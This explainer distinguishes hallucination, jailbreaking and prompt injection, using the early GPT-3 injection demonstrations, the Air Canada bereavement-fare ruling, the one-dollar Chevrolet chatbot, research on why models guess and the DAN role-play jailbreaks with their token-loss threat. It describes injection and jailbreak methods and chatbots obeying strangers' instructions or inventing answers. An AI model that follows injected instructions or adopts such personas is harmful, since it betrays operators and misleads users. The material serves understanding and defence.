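# Prompt injection and jailbreaking of chatbots, and how they differ from hallucination

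## What hallucination, jailbreaking and prompt injection mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models, which are large language models trained to hold a conversation by predicting text piece by piece. People often mix up the names for three of the ways these models sometimes give bad answers. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and it can happen without an attacker. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, untrusted text enters the model's input alongside the instructions of the company running the chatbot, and the model follows that text as if the company had written it.

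Hallucination, jailbreaking and prompt injection can produce output that looks the same. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it may have got the facts wrong (hallucination), a user may have persuaded it to ignore its training (jailbreaking), or a web page it read may have contained an instruction to give that advice (prompt injection). Better sources might fix the first problem but would do little for the other two.

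### One stream of text

The operator, which is the company or developer that deploys a chatbot, writes a set of instructions called the system prompt. The user's messages and the model's earlier answers come after it. If the chatbot can search the web, open files or call other software, the results are included too. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. To write a reply, it estimates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats.

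Role labels mark each stretch of text in the sequence as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Their names vary by provider. Boot.dev, a programming course, mentions "system", "user", "developer" and "assistant". The labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Training teaches a model to give more weight to text under one label than under another, but nothing outside that training enforces the difference. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for chatbots, describes the system prompt, user message and retrieved documents as arriving on one stream "with no enforced trust boundary between them". David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no separate categories of data and instructions, only a next token to predict.

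A model at first has no notion of which requests it should refuse. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict text from the internet and other sources, some of it vile. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues call this stage "oblivious to instructions" in *The Price of Intelligence*. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions properly followed, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, often in a single sentence saying that the model cannot help.

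A refusal is predicted text that safety training has made the likely continuation of certain requests. The training does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier about the forbidden subject. Russinovich and colleagues write that it also generalises imperfectly beyond its examples, and that a user's messages and the model's own replies can together lead a conversation into areas where the training no longer works well. Some companies therefore add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

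### One chatbot, three failures

Suppose a town's swimming pool puts a chatbot on its website. Its system prompt contains instructions to answer questions about the pool in plain, polite English, and to check the visitor reviews page when someone asks what the pool is like. The company that made the model has trained the model not to write abuse about private individuals.

A visitor asks whether the pool opens on Easter Monday. Nothing in the system prompt covers this. The chatbot replies that it opens at nine, and the visitor arrives to find the doors locked. That is a hallucination: the question was honest and the answer was made up. (Why models invent such things instead of admitting ignorance is a matter for the customer-service cases below.)

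Another visitor asks for a cruel poem about one of the lifeguards, and the chatbot refuses. The visitor then presents the request as part of a story, keeps at it for a few messages, and gets the poem. This is a jailbreak, and it hardly matters whether the poem is accurate.

A third visitor asks what other swimmers think of the pool. The chatbot opens the reviews page, where the owner of a rival pool has left a comment that includes an instruction for AI systems to recommend the rival. The chatbot then recommends the rival pool to the visitor. This is an indirect prompt injection because the untrusted text came from a web page. It could also have come from an email, a file or the output of a tool. The injection is direct if a visitor types the untrusted text into the chat, such as an order to drop its instructions and talk like a pirate.

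Three questions sort most bad answers. Is it false? Did someone cause it on purpose? Whose rule did it break?

| What the chatbot did | False? | Caused on purpose? | Whose rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented an Easter opening time | Yes | No | Nobody's in particular; the answer is just wrong |
| Wrote the cruel poem | Beside the point | Yes, by the user | The model maker's |
| Recommended the rival pool | Not necessarily | Yes, by the rival | The operator's |
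| Talked like a pirate | No | Yes, by the user | The operator's |

Russinovich and colleagues identify four kinds of hallucination: statements that contradict established facts, invented material such as a medical study that never took place, answers that contradict themselves, and summaries that leave out something essential. The fourth kind does not fit neatly into a definition based on false statements, but a summary that omits half of a treatment can do as much harm as one that gets the dose wrong. The researchers' article includes a hallucinated reference, with a note explaining that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented it and that no such supporting paper exists.

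An answer can be both false and caused by an attacker. If the rival's comment had instructed AI systems to say that the pool had closed for good, the chatbot would have repeated a falsehood, and someone who saw only the transcript might well have called it a hallucination. But the chatbot would have been following the rival's instruction, and giving it a more accurate timetable would leave it just as likely to follow the next one.

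Intent is the least reliable of the three tests, because text can steer a model without anyone meaning it to. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that has to offer a customer a discounted price and is given an internal price list, the customer's purchase history and an email to answer. The model might interpret something in that material as an instruction to send the customer the whole internal list. This is not an attack, because there is no attacker, but the underlying fault is the same one that prompt injection exploits, and an operator who looked only for attackers would miss it.

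### How prompt injection got its name

Several people noticed the weakness in 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May. GPT-3 was OpenAI's text-predicting model, which developers could rent and build into their own products. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack".

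The name caught on in September. Riley Goodside, another Twitter user, had posted experiments in which he told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them. On 12 September the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. He argued that it was a security hole rather than a curiosity, because businesses were already building products by adding customers' text to their own prompts. Willison (2025) later credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months earlier.

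A public demonstration followed within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work, and users found that it would follow instructions in their tweets. In one exchange that Willison reproduced, a user told the bot to make a threat against the president, and it answered that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The bot had followed the startup's instructions as well as the user's. Another user got it to reveal the startup's instructions, which called for a positive attitude to remote work in the "we" form.

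Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022) also reports that users got the bot to take responsibility for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up in 1986, before the bot existed, so the statement was obviously false, but it was exactly what the attackers had told the bot to say. It therefore counts as a prompt injection with false content under the three questions.

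The term "injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. An attacker can then type a "username" containing a punctuation mark that ends the name early, followed by their own command, such as one to delete the table of users. The database receives a single string and carries out both commands. Goodside's translation trick works the same way, in that a developer pastes a stranger's text into a command and part of that text acts as a command.

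Parameterised queries, however, reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database always treats that text as a value and never as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots and still followed instructions placed in the data slot. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a strict data format, much as web programmers once "escaped" dangerous characters, but another user soon found wording that defeated it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

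The database analogy explains fairly well how the attack gets in, but it fails when applied to the fix. A database engine runs commands and stores values as separate operations, and a programmer can make sure that a visitor's text is only ever stored. A language model has a single operation, predicting the next token from everything before it, so it has no such separation. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a complete fix. Filtering isn't a complete fix either, because there are endless ways to phrase "ignore your instructions" and a list of banned phrases will catch only some of them.

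David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage, and that a language model is unsuitable for jobs where the remaining risk is too high. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection as companies put language models into most of their software. Websites built on SQL spread before most of them had defences, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

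### A dispute over terms

By 2024 many people were using "prompt injection" for any message that made a chatbot misbehave. Willison (2024) objected in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt.

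Prompt injection requires joining untrusted text to trusted text, but that alone doesn't distinguish it from jailbreaking. Almost every chatbot on the market has a system prompt, so almost every message a user types is joined to trusted text, including the request for a cruel poem about a lifeguard. The two differ in what the user has to overcome, which is the model maker's training in the case of the poem and the operator's instructions in the case of the pirate voice. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* runs into the same difficulty. Sander Schulhoff, who wrote it and organised a large prompt-hacking competition, used to treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, until an online discussion involving Willison and Goodside changed his mind. He now describes jailbreaking as something done to a model "without any developer instructions". Taken literally, that would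 exclude almost all jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, since nearly all of those chatbots have system prompts.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of security risks many companies use as checklists, has defined prompt injection broadly from the start. An earlier version of its entry, *LLM01*, equated direct prompt injection with jailbreaking. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models on 3 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the new edition defines prompt injection as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from an attacker or an ordinary user. Respan reports that jailbreaking is now the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to break its safety rules.

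OWASP's list covers false answers in a separate entry, "Misinformation", which includes hallucination as one of several causes. The separation is useful because OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection could otherwise include an innocent question that happens to mislead a model. Expert opinion and recorded incidents rank the two risks very differently. OWASP's overall ranking gave 75% of the weight to a vote of practitioners and 25% to a collection of 6,639 classified incidents. Prompt injection came first overall, but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top by incidents. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it, because there would be just as few recorded cases if attackers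 seldom exploited the weakness.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems called ATLAS. It lists prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate techniques. *LLM Prompt Injection* covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its original ones. *LLM Jailbreak* covers getting a model to ignore or get round its safety behaviour, including by altering the model's internal numbers, which requires no injected prompt. This is a good reason not to treat jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The two entries still overlap, because *Direct*, the sub-entry on injections typed by the user, gives producing harmful content as an example of their purpose. The lifeguard poem would fit there too.

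Russinovich and colleagues distinguish the terms in another way, by who supplies the text. They call anything the user types to get round a restriction a jailbreak, even if the restriction appears only in the system prompt, and they call instructions hidden in material such as emails "indirect prompt injection". The visitor who makes the pool's chatbot talk like a pirate has therefore committed a prompt injection according to Willison and OWASP, but a jailbreak according to Russinovich and colleagues.

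Pillar Security, a vendor, grants that the broad usage has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, and that it keeps the classification simple. A single heading for "hostile text" may be enough for a team drawing up a first list of things to test, but a team buying or building a defence needs to distinguish the attacks. Pillar Security complains about products marketed as "prompt injection protection" with no indication of which attacks they cover. A filter that blocks users' requests for weapon recipes may not protect an email assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails. The victims also differ, since a jailbreaker usually gets the answer they wanted, whereas the target of an indirect injection may be a user who has no idea that anything happened.

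From here on, "prompt injection" has the narrow sense, in which a model obeys untrusted text as if it were the operator's instructions, and "jailbreak" means getting past safety training or safeguards. One attack can be both. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques but notes that an injection can be used to jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking tactics can enable an injection. The Twitter bot threatened the president because it treated a stranger's tweet as part of its instructions, so this was a prompt injection. If the same trick worked on a model trained not to make threats, it would also be a jailbreak.

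### Attack success rate

Researchers who test chatbots against either kind of attack usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the test counts as successful. Suppose a tester takes 50 requests that a model should refuse and words each in four ways. If 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 15%.

The same test could yield a different success rate. If the 30 successes fall on 20 different requests, a tester who counts by request will report 40%, because 20 of the 50 requests got through in at least one wording. The 40% figure matters more to a determined attacker, who can try again. The rate also depends on the judge, meaning the rule, person or model that decides whether an attempt worked. If a stricter judge rejects 10 of the 30 successes because the answers were useless, the rate falls from 15% to 10% although the chatbot has not changed. Some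 published tests have gone wrong in judging which attempts worked.

The wording of attacks can matter even more than how successes are counted. Willison quotes an experiment on how models misidentify the role a piece of text belongs to. The researchers slightly reworded attack texts so that they looked less like text a model associates with a particular role label, while keeping the meaning the same to a human reader. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

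## Two customer-service chatbots: an invented refund rule and a one-dollar car

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had to travel at once, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Air Canada had no such rule. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

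According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day for $794.98 and a return ticket on 16 November for $845.38 (all sums are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the two discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

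Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada was implying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. The airline relied on the terms of its tariff as well, but never supplied a copy.

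On 14 February 2024 Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. With taxes and fees, two bereavement tickets would have cost $979.48. Rivers subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that Moffatt was said to have paid and awarded the difference, $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so a slip in the arithmetic seems to have cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

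Nobody established that a language model was involved in the case, though commentators often cite it as an example of hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after Moffatt's question. The chatbot may have been an older kind that returns replies written by staff, in which case somebody at the airline probably wrote the wrong rule or failed to update an old one. Either way, Moffatt asked an honest question, got a false answer and lost money by believing it, and nobody had attacked the system.

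### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership. He noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and, to see how general it was, asked it to write a computer program in Python, which it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), screenshots spread across social media within hours and other people came to see what else the chatbot would do.

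One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot that its objective was to agree with anything the customer said, and that it should end every reply by declaring a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems went wrong. Bakke then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. The chatbot agreed and added the declaration. Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that Fraser got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included.

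Boing Boing (2023) called the episode prompt injection, and Bakke's message fits the narrow sense of the term. It gave the chatbot an objective and a rule about how to end each reply, which an operator would normally put in the system prompt. Bakke typed them into the chat as a customer, which makes the injection direct, and the model followed them as if they had come from the dealership. Fraser did much the same by explicitly claiming the operator's authority. White's request for a program differs because it gave the chatbot no new instructions about its job. It was an ordinary request that the dealership would presumably have preferred the chatbot to decline.

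The chatbot broke one of the dealership's business rules, which need not have involved safety training. Companies don't typically train models to refuse silly prices for cars, so a model could have accepted Bakke's instructions whether it had no safety training or refused every dangerous request.

The chatbot's reply was also false, since the offer was not legally binding, as Business Insider pointed out. But the model was repeating a statement Bakke had dictated, not guessing where it lacked information.

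The trick did not work reliably. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023), Aharon Horwitz, the chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, wrote that users made 3,000 attempts to get it to say silly things and that 99% of them failed. He did not explain how the company counted, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused and kept its replies to the subject of cars. If the figure is right, about 30 attempts succeeded, and a handful of screenshots were enough to embarrass the dealership. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that other dealers' chatbots held up better when a car magazine tried the same request.

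### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a chatbot that doesn't know a refund rule, or a swimming pool's Easter opening hours, so often invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they published a revised version in *Nature* the following April. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

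Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from examples and apply them to words it has rarely seen. This doesn't work for birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model will have seen Einstein's many times, but a private person's may appear only once in an obituary, or not at all. The model has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can produce a date in the right form even if it hasn't learned the real one.

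Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and the other half are false ones picked at random. To use a model as a quiz-taker, count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that:

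rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The division gives a small number for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and the first stage of training tends to shrink it. If the model has no information about the birthdays on the quiz, it can do little better than guess at random, so its quiz error rate is near one half, which puts the rate of false statements near 100%.

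For facts without a pattern, they also derive a rule of thumb that the model's hallucination rate after this first stage should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

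Rarity explains only some hallucinations. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) suggests that a neural network may simply store titles less well than a database does. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text. The theorem assumes error-free text, and the researchers expect real text to make hallucination more common.

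Later training is supposed to correct all this, and it does remove many errors. The researchers argue that it leaves others because of how developers test models. Most tests work like an exam with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. A guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0, so guessing pays. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and "I don't know" is still worth 0. With this penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. More generally, a penalty of *L* makes guessing worthwhile above a probability of *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). (The 2025 version pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

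Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, which favors versions that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini only 16.0%, which makes o4-mini look better. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, o4-mini would average about −2.1 points per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.5. GPT-5-mini's lower share of right answers was not due to less knowledge, since it got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2% when the researchers told both models to make their best guess.

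Kalai and colleagues therefore want the questions in the main tests to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

### Objections to the exam explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that incentives are the cause. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chat models, has to continue whatever text it receives and has no internal way to withhold an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a wording is, not whether a statement is true. Better scoring might then teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but not when to say it. Their remedy is an outside program, the "Licensing Oracle", which checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their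 tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that common wording does not guarantee truth, but models do learn to abstain selectively. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers. With moderate penalties, the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Whatever it used to tell them apart was good enough to be useful. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues agree that the first stage of training produces errors, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, bases its claim that hallucinations are not inevitable solely on a model's ability to abstain when uncertain.

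A narrower criticism is about what the theory counts as a "fact". In a 2024 forerunner by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements directly into valid ones and errors, but it does not address the hard practical question of who decides which statements are valid.

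Tests of whether models respond to a stated penalty cast the most doubt on the proposed remedy. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At the higher penalties, they would have scored better by answering nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models did not adjust to the penalty, and that telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

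A model may abstain often because of how the prompt is worded, without adjusting to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

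Kalai and colleagues got somewhat better results with four large models, which abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. These results don't refute the claim that exam-style scoring encourages guessing, since developers had presumably trained the models under such scoring. They suggest that stating a penalty in the prompt will achieve little unless developers also train models to act on it. Even that training may not be enough, because when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better.

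### What reduces hallucination

One remedy for hallucination is to let a chatbot search the web or the operator's own documents, so that it can base its answer on a page instead of on what it retained from training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucination. It would have suited Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a wrong answer that linked to the correct policy. It works less well when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that has learned to guess will then guess. It also doesn't help with mistakes unrelated to missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

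Developers can also train a model to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and the share it got right fell from about 89% to about 63%. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and kept right answers at 87.6%. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline every problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for abstaining cuts wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

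A third approach is to check an answer before the user sees it. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then checked whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise it abstained. The idea is that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented answers tend to vary, as the three birthdays invented for Kalai did.

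| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The figures for wrong answers are differences between rounded scores, so they could be off by a point. The check reduced wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but every model also lost some right answers. A company that cared only about the "right" columns would leave the check out, which is the researchers' complaint about current tests. SimpleQA asks obscure questions, such as which years a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so the rates for everyday questions are probably much lower. The companies have since released newer models.

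Published hallucination rates do not all measure the same thing. The website Live in the Future reports rates for three models from spring 2026, taken from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% is the share of the questions GPT-5.5 failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Because it got 57% of all the questions right, it gave wrong answers to about 37% of them. The website's figure of 1.5 false answers for every correct one comes from dividing 86 by 57, but the true figure is about 0.65.

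None of these remedies deals with what Bakke did. Even if the dealership had given its chatbot a perfect price list, following his instruction to agree with the customer would have meant ignoring it. Training to abstain helps when a model is unsure of a fact, but the chatbot could follow Bakke's instructions without being unsure of anything. If it had answered twice and compared the results, it could easily have agreed to the sale both times, because it would have been following the same instructions. A fact-checker might have caught the claim that the offer was legally binding, but it couldn't have checked "it's a deal," which is a promise rather than a factual claim.

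The dealership could have used a separate program to block any price that was not on its list. That would have stopped both the one-dollar Tahoe and a price that the model made up by itself. But it would only have limited what the chatbot could offer, without making the model more truthful or less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Bakke could still have had it agree to false statements that didn't involve a price.

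### Who is responsible

Rivers said Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers also wrote that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

No court ruled on the one-dollar Tahoe, and a small-claims decision from British Columbia would not bind a court in California. But Rivers's test shows how the two cases differ. Bakke would have failed the requirement of reasonable reliance, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise after ordering the other side to agree to everything and supplying the words of the promise. He had not lost any money either.

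Fullpath blamed the users. In a statement that Gizmodo published, it called them "pranksters", said a new update would identify and ban them, and pointed to a disclaimer on every chat telling customers to check information with the dealership. Horwitz wrote that the system had "performed exactly as designed" in a post that also announced new measures to prevent a repeat. He was more candid with Business Insider, saying that anyone who wants to get a chatbot to do silly tricks can do it. An operator that knows this can fairly refuse to honour a deal obtained by such a trick, but it can't call the trick unforeseeable, and it has good reason to require a person's approval before a chatbot agrees a price.

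The disclaimer might protect a company less against an honest customer. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the correct policy, and Rivers still saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An explicit warning is stronger than a link, so another tribunal might decide differently. But a company that offers a chatbot as a source of information would struggle to argue that nobody should have believed it.

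Blame is harder to assign when the attacker and the customer are different people. If a rival's comment on a reviews page made the swimming pool's chatbot announce that the pool had closed, a visitor might cancel a paid-for trip. The pool could truthfully say that somebody had tricked its chatbot, but the visitor would have relied on the chatbot as reasonably as Moffatt did. The dispute would then be about whether the pool had taken reasonable care to keep strangers' instructions out.

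## "Do Anything Now" and the named jailbreak techniques that followed

A year before Chris Bakke got past a car dealer's instructions, other people tried to get past the safety training that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. The trick that became the standard example of a jailbreak was to ask the chatbot to play a role.

### A character without rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December a 22-year-old student, who gave only his first name, Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that made the chatbot answer as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character not bound by OpenAI's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), Walker got the idea from a Reddit forum where users were sharing ways to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or discuss politics in the voice of a teenager. As DAN, ChatGPT gave an opinion of Hitler, which it normally declined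 to do. It also said that the CIA had killed President Kennedy, and it predicted the day, hour and minute in 2045 when AI would become too clever for people to control.

The date in 2045 that DAN gave was a hallucination that resulted from a jailbreak. Walker's prompt removed a refusal, and the model made up a date in its place. Nobody told it what date to give, whereas Bakke dictated the false statement that the Chevrolet chatbot repeated. OpenAI's training on what the model should not do had covered pretending to know about current events, so a persona that got round this training could weaken the protection against invented answers as well as offensive ones.

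Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. Users changed the wording until it worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which Vice dates to 4 February, added a game in which the character lost tokens for slipping back into ChatGPT's usual manner and would cease to exist if it ran out. DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" followed three days later, after which OpenAI appeared to add more filters.

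The threat was empty, because users can't switch ChatGPT off, yet many people reported that it worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only predicting words. When people write about a character facing death, the character is usually frightened and obeys, so the model is likely to produce a similar response.

Most of the people involved seem to have done it for amusement. David Blunk, who came up with DAN 3.0, told Business Insider that there was a "fun side" to getting ChatGPT to break the rules, and DAN 5.0's creator called it "a fun task". In a blog post that month, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused outputs it shouldn't and sometimes "doesn't refuse when it should" (Fortune, 2023); fixing either fault tends to make the other worse.

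### Jailbreaks in the wild

DAN was one of many jailbreak prompts. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets over the year to December 2023. (They first released the study in August 2023 and later extended it.) They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks and grouped these by similarity into 131 clusters. Twenty-eight user accounts refined their prompts for more than 100 days. Over the year, jailbreaks moved from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, where anyone could copy one without understanding why it worked.

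The researchers then tested 55 of the prompts on six models. They wrote 390 questions, 30 on each of 13 forbidden subjects, and asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. The five most effective prompts had an attack success rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. These were the best in the collection, so an ordinary jailbreak copied from Reddit would have done worse.

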